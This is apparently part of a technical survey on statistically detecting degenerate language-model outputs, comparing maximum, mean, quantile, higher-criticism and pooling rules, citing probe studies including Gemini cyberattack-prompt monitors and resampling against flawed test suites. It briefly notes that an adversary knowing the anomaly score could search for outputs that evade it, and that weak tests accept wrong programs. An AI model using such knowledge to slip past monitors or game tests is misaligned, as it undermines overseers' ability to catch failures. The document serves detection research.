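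If the correlation is known, dividing by the correct standard deviation corrects for it. Enikeeva and colleagues assume that both the correlation and the length of the stretch are known, and they leave open whether the same limit holds otherwise. Shuffling tokens to set the threshold would destroy the correlation and make the threshold much too low. Calibrating on whole healthy outputs, as De Negri and colleagues did, is safer because these outputs contain the same dependence as the ones under test.

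### Scores with other tails

The penalties based on √(2 log(n/w)) come from the Gaussian tail, so scores with heavier tails cause false alarms, mostly in short windows. If healthy scores are exponential with the same standard deviation, about 33 of 10,000 single tokens exceed the threshold of 4.71, and the scan fires on almost every record. The sum of 100 such scores is much closer to Gaussian and exceeds the threshold in only about one in 60,000 windows.

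One solution is the blocked scan, which takes its thresholds from simulated or real healthy data. Another is to replace each score with its rank in the record and scan the ranks, whose sums are close to Gaussian even for fairly short windows. But ranks discard the size of an extreme score, so in a record of 10,000 tokens, the highest-ranked token by itself always gives a standardized value of only 1.73. It takes at least eight top-ranked tokens in a row to exceed 4.71. A rank scan therefore suits loops, but it can't replace the single-score maximum for detecting isolated faults.

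Ranks also compare a record only with itself, so no window is unusual when an output loops from its first token to its last or when every reply in a run is empty. Detecting these cases requires a baseline from healthy records.

### Outputs of different lengths

A longer output has more windows, so its maximum tends to be higher. With 40-token windows and independent Gaussian scores, the highest standardized window sum is typically about 2.2 in a 500-token output and 3.0 in a 4,000-token output. If the same threshold is used for both lengths, most false alarms will come from the longer outputs.

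This effect can make a worthless detector look good. De Negri and colleagues included a control that flags tokens at random. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen degenerate answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and the control's would be 0.5 if all answers had the same length. It scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on the three models, because looping answers run to the token limit and give it more tokens to flag. A rule that flags an answer only when it reaches the limit scored above 0.998. A scan with an AUROC of 0.95 on such data may therefore be detecting little besides length.

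Thresholds for separate length bands would remove most of this effect. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for position by scoring 64-token windows, each overlapping the next by half, and ranking each only against reference windows from about the same place in an output. According to the paper, this corrects for gradual drift along the output, but overlapping windows are still not interchangeable, so the ranks cannot be treated as independent p-values.

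Matching by length or position also requires healthy outputs that are long enough. On two of De Negri and colleagues' three models, loops typically began after a healthy answer would have ended, so there are few healthy windows to compare with at those positions.

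## When does the maximum detect more than a mean or a quantile?

A scan finds degenerate outputs that are next to each other. If they are scattered through a run, a detector can use only their scores, not their order. It could use the maximum, the mean or a high quantile. The best choice depends on how many outputs are degenerate and how far their scores stand out from the rest.

Statisticians study this choice with the *sparse-mixture model*. A healthy run consists of n independent anomaly scores from a standard Gaussian distribution. In a faulty run, each score has a small probability ε of coming from a Gaussian with the same spread but a higher mean, μ:

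healthy: X_i ~ N(0, 1)

faulty: X_i ~ (1 − ε) N(0, 1) + ε N(μ, 1)

The detector only has to decide whether ε is zero. It doesn't have to say which outputs are faulty.

### Two faults in a run of 10,000

With n = 10,000, each alarm is set to fire on 5% of healthy runs. In the first fault, 5 outputs score 5 standard deviations too high. This adds 25 to the sum of the scores, but the sum of 10,000 healthy scores has a standard deviation of 100, so the mean rises by only 0.25 standard errors. The alarm on the mean fires when the mean is more than 1.645 standard errors too high, which happens in 8% of runs with this fault, compared with 5% of healthy runs. The alarm on the maximum fires when the highest score exceeds 4.41. Each of the five outputs has a 72% chance of exceeding this threshold, so the maximum detects the fault in 99.8% of runs.

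In the second fault, 500 outputs score 1 standard deviation too high. This moves the mean by 5 standard errors, so the mean detects the fault more than 99.9% of the time. The maximum detects it only 19% of the time, because a score raised by 1 exceeds 4.41 only if it would have exceeded 3.41 without the fault, and only about one in 3,100 would.

The alarm for the 99th percentile fires when the 100th-highest of the 10,000 scores exceeds 2.39. The first fault puts about five more scores above this threshold, but the number of healthy scores above it varies by about nine from run to run, so the alarm fires only 13% of the time. With the second fault, it fires 98% of the time.

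### How many faulty outputs favour each statistic

These cases are extremes. The next table shows how large μ must be for each statistic to detect a fault 80% of the time, again with n = 10,000 and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Faulty outputs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 249 | never | 5.2 |
| 10 | 25 | never | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.5 |

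"Never" means that no shift is large enough. However extreme a faulty output is, it adds at most one to the number of scores above a given level, and the 99th percentile needs at least 23 extra scores to reach 80%. Of these three statistics, the maximum is the best choice for up to about 40 faulty outputs, the 99th percentile for about 40 to 200, and the mean for more than that. If the choice is just between the maximum and the mean, the maximum is better up to about 110 faulty outputs and the mean is better beyond that.

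Many tests use the sum of squared scores instead of the mean, which also makes them sensitive to scores that are too low. *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares this sum with the maximum when there is a single large effect among n scores. The effect must be of order n^(1/4) for the sum of squares to detect it, but only about √(2 log n) for the maximum. For n = 10,000, these expressions equal 10 and 4.3.

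### The detection boundary

The theory describes what happens as n grows. It writes the fraction of faulty outputs and the size of the shift as

ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r log n)

so a larger β means a rarer fault and a larger r a stronger one. About n^(1−β) outputs are faulty. With n = 10,000, that is 100 outputs for β = 1/2 and 10 for β = 3/4.

The position of the maximum follows from a short calculation. The highest healthy score is near √(2 log n). The highest of the n^(1−β) faulty scores is near μ + √(2(1 − β) log n), which equals √(2 log n) times √r + √(1 − β). The faulty outputs stand out if that factor is above 1, so the maximum needs

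r > (1 − √(1 − β))²

A detector can do better by looking lower down. Count the scores above the level √(2q log n), for some q between 0 and 1. Ignoring factors that grow only like powers of log n, about n^(1−q) healthy scores exceed this level, and chance makes that number vary by about n^((1−q)/2). When q is above r, the faulty outputs add about n^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²). The fault becomes visible if this excess grows faster than the chance variation, which requires

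(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)² > 0

The left side is largest at q = 4r, where the condition reduces to r > β − 1/2. The best level is therefore twice the shift. Faulty scores are most common near μ, but healthy scores thin out so fast that faulty ones make up a much larger share of the scores at 2μ. If r is above 1/4, 2μ is beyond the range of healthy scores, so the best level is q = 1 and the condition is the same as for the maximum.

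Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, build on earlier work by Ingster, who showed that no test can do better than this. The *detection boundary*, the smallest r at which reliable detection is possible for large n, is

- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4;
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Below the boundary, even the likelihood-ratio test, which uses the true β and r, becomes no better than guessing as n grows. The second formula gives the maximum's boundary over the whole range. The maximum is therefore optimal when there are fewer than about n^(1/4) faulty outputs, but not when there are between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same boundary as the maximum, so it isn't optimal in that range either.

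For 10,000 outputs, the disputed range is 10 to 100 faulty ones. With 40 faulty outputs (β = 0.6), the optimal boundary is a shift of 1.36 standard deviations, and the maximum's is slightly higher at 1.58. Both figures are too low for a run of this size. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the maximum needs a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations to detect 40 faulty outputs 80% of the time.

The second fault above, with 500 faulty outputs, has β = 0.33, which is outside this theory's range. Arias-Castro and colleagues find that the sum of squares is essentially optimal for β below 1/2.

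### Higher criticism

A detector that counts scores above the best level has to know μ, which nobody does in practice. *Higher criticism* solves this by trying every level. The idea goes back to a story that John Tukey told his statistics class in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds 11 of them significant at the 5% level and is proud of the result, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the surplus of significant results in standard errors. Donoho and Jin take the largest such surplus over all significance levels. Let N(t) be the number of scores above t, and p(t) the probability that one healthy score exceeds t. Then

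HC = max over t of (N(t) − n·p(t)) / √(n·p(t)(1 − p(t)))

where t ranges over the upper half of the healthy distribution.

The two faults show why higher criticism adapts to unknown sparsity. With 5 outputs shifted by 5, the expected surplus is 7.5 standard errors above t = 4 but only 0.2 above t = 1.5. With 500 outputs shifted by 1, it is 1.2 standard errors above t = 4 and 4.8 above t = 1.5. Higher criticism searches over all levels, so it finds the right one in both cases without prior information about the fault. Donoho and Jin prove that it detects every fault above the optimal boundary, for every β between 1/2 and 1. In theory, this search requires only a slightly higher alarm threshold, because in healthy data HC grows only like √(2 log log n), about 2.1 for n = 10,000.

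In practice the threshold must be higher, because the smallest p-value alone pushes HC above 4.2 in 5% of healthy runs. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires a threshold of at least 4.2, which leaves little margin below the 4.8 expected from the second fault. For this reason, Donoho and Jin also define a *modified higher criticism*, which skips p-values below 1/n and has much thinner tails in healthy data.

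The advantage can also take enormous samples to appear. Donoho and Jin calculate the expected surplus at the theoretically best level for β = 1/2 and r = 0.05. With 10 billion scores, 100,000 of them about 1.5 standard deviations too high, the surplus is 2.3 standard errors, which is less than the HC of about 2.5 that healthy data typically produce at that size. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) uses higher criticism to detect watermarked text from language models, and its experiments also suggest that higher criticism may approach optimality slowly as the sample grows. In *On Minimax Exponents of Sparse Testing*, Mukherjee and Sen (2020) give preliminary evidence that tests which adapt to unknown sparsity have higher error rates than a test designed for a known sparsity.

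### When the shifts vary

The case against the maximum assumes that all faulty outputs have the same μ. Li and Fithian (2020, *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*) point out that real effects usually vary in size, which changes the result.

The maximum detects a fault much more often when the fault shifts some outputs far more than others, while the mean and the 99th percentile gain little. Suppose 40 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, with an average shift of 2. If every shift is exactly 2, the maximum detects the fault 31% of the time. If the shifts follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, it does so 99.5% of the time, because a few of the 40 outputs are far above the rest. In both cases, the mean detects the fault 20% of the time, and the 99th percentile just over 40%.

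Li and Fithian prove a general version of this. They draw the shifts from a distribution of fixed shape whose scale can change with n. If its tail is no lighter than Gaussian, the maximum is optimal for every β above 1/2, including the disputed range. The proof also needs the tail to be regular, meaning that the logarithm of the tail probability behaves roughly like a power of the shift, with an exponent of at most 2. Without this condition, the maximum can fail to be optimal, as they show by constructing an irregular distribution with large shifts.

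With Gaussian shifts, the reason is easy to see. If the shifts have mean 0 and standard deviation τ, a faulty score has variance 1 + τ². The highest of n^(1−β) such scores is near √(1 + τ²) · √(2(1 − β) log n), which exceeds √(2 log n) if

τ > √(β/(1 − β))

Arias-Castro and colleagues had already shown that this is the best possible boundary for Gaussian effects, and that both the maximum and higher criticism reach it.

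Modified higher criticism does badly when the shifts have polynomial tails, as in a Student distribution, because the evidence is then in a handful of huge scores with p-values below 1/n, which the test skips. Li and Fithian prove that at the critical rate, where the scale is just large enough for detection, the modified test eventually has no power beyond its false-alarm rate. The maximum's power approaches 1 as the constant in front of the critical rate increases. The original higher criticism still works, since it can raise an alarm on the smallest p-value alone.

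Li and Fithian's simulations used 50,000 scores. When the shifts followed a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the maximum was as powerful as higher criticism if fewer than about 220 scores were faulty. If about 1,900 or more were faulty, the maximum was the weakest of the six tests and the sum of squares was the strongest. Li and Fithian conclude that when higher criticism beats the maximum, faults are probably common enough for the sum of squares to beat both. They also warn that slight correlations between scores can make higher criticism give far too many false alarms, whereas a Bonferroni correction controls the maximum's false alarm rate under any dependence.

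The maximum can also be a good choice when scores are counts, such as the number of repeated lines in an output. In *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, Arias-Castro and Wang (2015) find the same boundaries as in the Gaussian case when healthy counts average well above log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 outputs. When healthy counts average well below log n, a Bonferroni test on the most extreme count is optimal for every β above 1/2.

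In the disputed range, the maximum is therefore weak mainly against faults that raise all affected scores by nearly the same modest amount. Identical strings could have this effect. If a judge gave the same colon a score of 2 every time, the maximum would miss the cluster, but a count of scores near 2 would reveal it.

### Compromises between the mean and the maximum

An *exceedance count* is the number of scores above a fixed level t. Testing an upper quantile is equivalent, because the 100th-highest score is above t exactly when at least 100 scores are. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, gives the detection boundary for a count at a level that a fraction n^(−s) of healthy scores exceed. The count works only for β up to (1 + s)/2. If faults are rarer than that, no shift of the size this theory considers is large enough for the count to detect them.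 With 10,000 scores, the 99th percentile corresponds to s = 1/2, so its limit is β = 3/4, or ten faulty outputs. The 80% criterion was stricter and needed at least 23. Higher criticism reaches the optimal boundary because it includes the best count for every β.

Ranks between the 100th and the first give intermediate results. The table covers the two faults in 10,000 outputs again and adds two other compromises.

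| Statistic | 5 outputs shifted by 5 | 500 outputs shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 100th-highest score | 13% | 98% |
| 20th-highest score | 34% | 81% |
| 5th-highest score | 94% | 49% |
| Maximum | 99.8% | 19% |
| Soft maximum, b = 1 | about 95% | over 99.9% |
| Maximum and mean together | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A *top-k mean* averages the k highest scores, so it uses their sizes as well as their number. One huge score can raise this mean, but by less than it raises the maximum. Kim and Akritas (2010), in *Order Thresholding*, tested the sum of the k largest squared scores on samples of 500. Their simulations suggest that the best k is about the number of shifted scores. With 17 shifted scores, power was 87% for k = 15, 84% for k = 40 and 65% for the sum of all 500. The number of shifted scores isn't known in advance, but estimating k from the data gave 86% power. The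 small drop in power between k = 15 and k = 40 also suggests that a rough guess is good enough.

A *soft maximum* includes every score but gives high ones much more weight:

S_b = (1/b) · log[(e^(bX_1) + ... + e^(bX_n))/n]

The soft maximum is close to the ordinary mean when b is near zero and approaches the maximum as b grows. Exponential weights make sense because, when ε is small, the likelihood-ratio test for a known shift μ is nearly equivalent to averaging e^(μX), which is the soft maximum with b = μ. This is why b = 1 does so well on the second fault in the table. It also happens to do well on the first.

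This result depends on the Gaussian tail. If healthy scores are exponential with mean 1, then e^X has a power-law tail so heavy that its mean is infinite, and the largest score dominates the average. Something similar happens with steeper weights. In *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*, Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025) average 1/p over all p-values, which they describe as a smoothed maximum. In their simulations with 50,000 scores, this average had almost the same power as the maximum, and only slightly more when faults were common.

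The *p-norm*, (|X_1|^p + ... + |X_n|^p)^(1/p), is another way to move between the extremes. It is equivalent to the sum of squares for p = 2 and approaches the largest absolute score as p grows. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2021), in *Consistency of p-norm based tests in high dimensions*, prove that, as n grows, a test with a larger finite p detects every kind of fault that a test with a smaller p does, and some others. This ranking does not extend to the maximum, which misses some faults that finite powers detect. The result describes which faults a test will detect with near certainty once n is large enough, so it doesn't settle which p is best for a run of 10,000.

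The simplest compromise is to run two tests and split the false-alarm rate equally between them. In the last row of the table, an alarm fires if either the maximum or the mean crosses its own 2.5% threshold. This raises the maximum's threshold only from 4.41 to 4.56. Li and Fithian tried a similar hybrid of the maximum and the sum of squares, and it matched or beat higher criticism at every sparsity level with Laplace shifts. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) reports a comparable result on 200 variables, with the total effect size fixed as the number of affected variables rose from 1 to 20. The maximum lost power as the effect spread, the sum gained a little, and a combined test stayed close to the better of the two.

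For most teams, the pair is probably a better choice than higher criticism because both tests are easy to calibrate and the alarm also shows which kind of fault triggered it. The pair is weakest when 40 to 200 outputs in 10,000 are faulty, and an exceedance count is a useful third test in that range.

### Empty replies and mild repetition

These results come from theory and simulated scores, and none of the papers tested degenerate outputs. Applying them to degenerate outputs requires working out how many outputs a fault affects and how much it raises their scores.

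A few empty replies are the clearest example of a rare, strong fault, if the anomaly score measures something like length. Suppose 3 of 10,000 replies are empty and score 8 standard deviations above average. The maximum is almost certain to detect them, but the mean moves by only 0.24 standard errors. A single agent run with no actions, or one answer that repeats a sentence until the length limit, is the same kind of fault.

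The maximum is a poor choice for detecting mild repetition spread throughout a run. A heavily compressed model, for example, might reuse phrases slightly more often in every answer without any answer looking broken. If all 10,000 repetition scores rise by 0.05 standard deviations, the mean rises by 5 standard errors, and a test on the mean detects the change almost every time. A test on the 99th percentile detects it 38% of the time. A test on the maximum raises an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing has changed.

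Other faults fall in between, such as when 1% of replies give a stock opener instead of an answer. If the detector gives these replies the same moderately high score, an exceedance count is the natural choice. If they come in a burst, a scan is better still. With a yes-or-no detector, the mean and the count are the same test, and the maximum only shows whether the detector flagged anything.

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of statistic. For example, the degenerate output "Thought process:" has a repetition score of zero, so neither the maximum nor an upper quantile of repetition scores can detect it. An adversary who knows which score is used can search for such outputs.

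An alarm on the mean also requires knowing the healthy average to within about 0.01 standard deviations, which is the standard error of the mean over 10,000 outputs. A slightly different mix of prompts could easily raise all the scores by 0.05 standard deviations, and the alarm would fire just as reliably as it does for mild repetition. So small a shift hardly affects the maximum. An alarm on the mean therefore needs a healthy run on the same prompts for comparison, preferably a larger one, since a baseline of equal size adds as much uncertainty as the run being tested.

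## Which way of combining scores has worked best on language-model outputs?

Nearly all direct comparisons test ways of scoring a single text, rather than ways of screening a whole run for degenerate outputs. They combine a number or vector for each token into one score for the text, a step called *pooling*. The detectors are meant to find factual errors, dangerous requests or faulty code, and very few of the tests include blank or looping replies. The results therefore apply to degenerate outputs only by analogy, with each token standing for an output and each text for a run.

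Under the theory in the previous section, the maximum of the token scores should improve relative to their mean as a text gets longer, if the signal is confined to a few tokens. If s of n tokens score μ standard deviations too high, the mean rises by sμ/√n standard errors. When a text grows from 256 to 1,024 tokens and s stays the same, this rise halves. The highest score expected among healthy tokens increases only from about 3.3 to 3.7 standard deviations, by the rough formula √(2 log n).

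### Factual errors in long answers

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained detectors for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A small network turns each token's hidden state (a vector of the model's internal activations) into 256 learned features. The detector pools each feature over all tokens, then takes a learned weighted sum of the results. Its two versions differ only in whether they pool by the maximum or the mean.

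On four sets of short questions whose answers averaged 6 to 35 tokens, the maximum had the higher AUROC for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its average lead was 0.015 to 0.021, depending on the model. Fujikawa and Sato then used LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Average answer length | Mean | Maximum | Lead in points |
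|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 391 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 237 | 0.669 | 0.750 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 922 | 0.728 | 0.849 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 241 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 983 | 0.742 | 0.788 | 4.6 |

The maximum had the highest AUROC of all the detectors in all six settings. Its lead over the mean grew for the two models whose answers became about four times as long, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers only doubled in length. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. The prompts and the shares of hallucinated answers also differed between the two limits, so Fujikawa and Sato warn against attributing the change to length alone. At the longer limit, they also had only 69 hallucinated training answers from Mistral-Nemo and 35 from Llama-3.3-70B.

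This maximum is also not quite the M_n of the earlier sections, because each of the 256 features can take its highest value from a different token. How well the maximum works depends heavily on the features. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw hidden states and applied the network afterwards, the maximum did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12 short-answer settings. A high value in a raw hidden state need not mean anything, so the maximum may be mostly noise.

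Some of the advantage may come from training. If only s of T tokens activate a feature, averaging over all of them also shrinks the gradient, which is used to update the network's weights. Fujikawa and Sato prove that the squared size of the gradient is then larger under max pooling by a factor of order (T/s)², assuming the other tokens contribute nothing. With 5 informative tokens out of 500, the gradient would be roughly 100 times as large.

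The maximum can also work better than the average in short texts when the signal is local. *FLARE* (2026) describes a system that gives each symbol in a program a suspicion score, combines the scores for each line and passes the result to GPT-4o-mini, which repairs the code. Using the maximum score per line instead of the average raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 59.4% to 65.1% on the benchmark LiveCodeBench and from 62.5% to 69.7% on BigCodeBench. A single wrong symbol can break a line, and averaging its score with those of the correct symbols makes it harder to detect.

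### Signals spread over the whole text

Averaging worked better than taking the maximum when McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets. The best rules were the plain mean and two weighted averages, one weighted by the probe's own scores and the other by a learned function of the activations. These three differed little. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to them only on a set of medical dialogues, and the last token alone did consistently badly.

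McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, while in the medical dialogues a few specific words may be enough. If so, the results fit the theory, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tested several ways of aggregating scores and also chose the mean. They predict whether an answer is correct from how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. If p_j is the share of attention on token j, the score is 1 − Σ p_j². This is zero when all attention is on one token and 0.9 when it is divided equally among ten. Averaged over tokens and all attention heads, the score reached an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, better than six other scores that also need no training. The final answers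 averaged only 6 to 48 tokens, so taking the mean diluted extreme values little, which left the maximum little advantage.

Other results are mixed even within one project. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best rule depended on the behaviour and the data, although they did not try the maximum. They also dealt with dilution more directly by excluding from pooling the formatting tokens that were identical in every example, which made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training data.

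### Attacks in very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worked with much longer texts. Their probes use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, so they score inputs, not outputs. Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and chose the thresholds on other short ones. The long test prompts combined a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

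Their baseline, an attention probe, has several heads. Head h gives token j a value v_hj and a weight proportional to e^(a_hj), where a_hj is a learned attention score, and then takes the weighted average of the values. This is called softmax weighting. The *hard maximum* ignores the weights and takes the highest value in each head:

score = Σ_h max_j v_hj

A third rule takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which combines attention with the max of rolling means.

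| Rule | Missed attacks, short | False alarms, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax weighting | 10.0% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Softmax in training, hard maximum in scoring | 8.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Hard maximum in both | 15.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling means | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Softmax weighting, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

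On short prompts, softmax weighting beat the hard maximum, with fewer missed attacks at the same false-alarm rate. On long prompts, it missed nearly nine attacks in ten. (The paper's text describes its problem on long prompts as too many alarms, but the results show the opposite.)

The likely cause is dilution. Suppose an attack takes up 1,000 tokens among 900,000 others. To supply half of the average, each attack token needs 900 times the weight of an ordinary token, so its attention score must be higher by log 900, or 6.8. Training on short prompts does not require a probe to learn such a large difference.

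The hard maximum avoids dilution, but a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.8% on long ones, as we would expect if each long prompt were equivalent to about 27 independent short ones. That number is about 31 for the probe that used the hard maximum only in scoring. For rolling means it is less than 2, probably because a single odd token has less effect on an average over ten tokens.

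These error rates depend on thresholds set for short prompts, so they don't measure how well each rule could separate long attacks from harmless long prompts. A lower threshold might let softmax weighting catch many of the attacks it missed, and a higher one might remove many of the hard maximum's false alarms. Training on long prompts also largely solved the problem for softmax weighting, but took 22 times the training resources.

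The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, rolling means had a total error of 2.6%, softmax weighting had 3.5% despite its failure on long attacks, and the hard maximum had 5.4%. They selected the rolling-means probe for further experiments but could not reliably distinguish it from their other top probes.

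### Between the mean and the maximum

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested intermediate rules on mathematics and science problems. A model solves each problem 512 times. The method then keeps the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence and takes a weighted vote on their answers. Confidence at a token is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. The rules differ in how they combine these token values into one score for the whole solution.

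One measure takes the lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. Because low confidence is the warning sign, this minimum is the maximum of rolling means with the sign reversed. Another measure averages the lowest 10% of windows, and a third averages the whole solution. The table gives the accuracy of the vote, averaged over 23 combinations of model and dataset.

| Confidence of a solution | Accuracy |
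|---|---|
| No filtering, simple majority vote | 83.0% |
| Average of the whole solution | 83.9% |
| Average of the lowest 10% of windows | 84.0% |
| Lowest window of 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Lowest window of 1,024 tokens | 84.0% |
| Lowest window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Average of the last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Average of the last 10% of tokens | 84.6% |

The lowest window scored 84.4% and the overall average 83.9%, but almost all of this difference comes from one of the 23 combinations. In that combination, GPT-OSS-120B on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, the lowest window scored 92.0%, the overall average 80.3%, and a simple majority vote 92.9%. When confidence only weights the votes, without filtering, all of the rules score about 83%.

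Length alone does not give the maximum an advantage. DeepSeek-8B's solutions to the HMMT problems averaged about 29,000 tokens, yet the overall average did better than the lowest window, by 84.3% to 79.0%. This may be because low confidence is spread through bad solutions, or because good solutions contain uncertain stretches that the model later resolves. The good results for the last tokens suggest that it helps to know where in a solution to look, which would make a search over windows unnecessary.

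Window length can matter as much as the choice between a minimum and an average. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also averages the lowest 10% of windows. On all three datasets, as the windows became longer, this score got worse at separating correct from incorrect solutions and then improved.

In other cases the choice of rule makes little difference. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) measures confidence from the 10% of tokens with the lowest probability. Averaging over all tokens instead gave nearly the same rankings, with a correlation of 0.983.

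Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum instead of choosing between them. They estimate F, the distribution of entropy for single tokens in correct answers, and score an answer by

√(F(mean entropy) · F(maximum entropy))

The combined score had the best average rank among 44 ways of summarizing the entropies, across ten models and eight question-answering datasets. However, its gain over a purely mean-based score was small. For the two models in the paper's main table, the gain averaged 0.5 points of AUROC (Llama-3-8B) and 0.4 points (GPT-4o-mini), and the combined score was better in 10 of 16 comparisons.

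With this formula, the maximum can help only a little in long answers. If the n tokens of a correct answer are independent, F of their maximum averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 100. F can't exceed 1, so an extreme token in a 100-token answer typically raises the score by only about half a percent. Using F^n for the maximum would correct for length, because a longer answer would need a more extreme token to get the same value.

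### Mismatched rules and unmatched lengths

The clearest evidence against the maximum comes from a test that was unfavourable to it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For both concepts and all three models, the probe's score at the last token separated the two classes better than its maximum score over all tokens. But they had fitted each probe to last-token activations. The fitting never required low scores at earlier tokens, so an irrelevant word in the middle of a text could easily have the highest score.

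The Gemini probes provide a cleaner test of training with one rule and scoring with another. Using the hard maximum in training as well as scoring reduced false alarms on long prompts from 44.0% to 7.8%, but the probe then missed 0.4% of long attacks instead of none. But a mismatch isn't always harmful. When Kramár and colleagues scored their rolling-means probe with the hard maximum, it missed 1.7% of long attacks and gave false alarms on 1.9% of long harmless prompts, close to its usual results.

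Differences in length are harder to rule out. AUROC doesn't correct for them, and even random flags scored about 0.9 in the loop experiment of De Negri and colleagues. The maximum tends to rise with length, so if hallucinated answers are longer than correct ones, part of its AUROC comes from length. The hallucination studies did not compare the rules on answers of equal length, so length could explain part of the maximum's lead. The lowest-window rule of Fu and colleagues favours short solutions because longer ones have more windows that could score low.

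Whether the signal is local explains the results better than length does. The maximum helped with finding single wrong symbols in short lines of code, but not with measuring confidence in solutions of 29,000 tokens. When the signal is local, as with an attack in a code repository, length makes the mean much worse, but it also makes an uncorrected maximum give more false alarms.

### Blank replies and loops

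The pooling rule hardly matters for the shortest degenerate outputs. A lone colon, for example, is usually one token, so its mean, maximum and last-token scores are the same, and whether a detector catches it depends on that token's score.

Loops contain enough tokens for the combining rule to matter. A mean or a wide window suits a loop that fills most of an answer, while a few repeated sentences in a long answer are a local signal. But the uncertainty scores in this section are misleading for many loops, because a looping model often becomes nearly certain of each next token. Such a loop would raise a solution's average confidence and leave its lowest-confidence window unchanged, so filtering by the average would favour the solution, and filtering by the lowest window would give no reason to reject it. Detecting such a loop would require looking for the window with the *highest* confidence,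 as the entropy detector of De Negri and colleagues in effect does.

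## Does the highest evaluator score point to a good output or a spurious one?

Suppose a model can't solve a certain programming task, and a test suite wrongly accepts 0.5% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of 200 attempts is accepted is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. A user who samples up to 200 times and keeps the first program that passes will therefore probably end up with an incorrect program.

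When nobody knows the quality of the outputs, a high maximum can mean that the model produced something good or that the evaluator made a mistake, and drawing more outputs makes both more likely.

### Sampling until something passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 programs per task from models of varying strength on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They ran the programs that passed the benchmark's own tests through a much larger hidden test suite. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the larger suite. For some models, even the programs that passed the benchmark's tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

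They also calculated the best number of attempts if a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong program that passes loses several. With a 4-point penalty, the best number was five or fewer for all four models tested, even though extra attempts lost no points. This is because a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

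A made-up example gives about the same number. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks with probability 50% per attempt and can't solve the other half, where the tests wrongly accept 0.5% of attempts. On the easy tasks, the fifth attempt is the first success 3.1% of the time and the sixth 1.6%. On the impossible tasks, each additional attempt lowers the expected score by about 4 × 0.5%, or 2% of a point. The expected score is therefore highest with five attempts.

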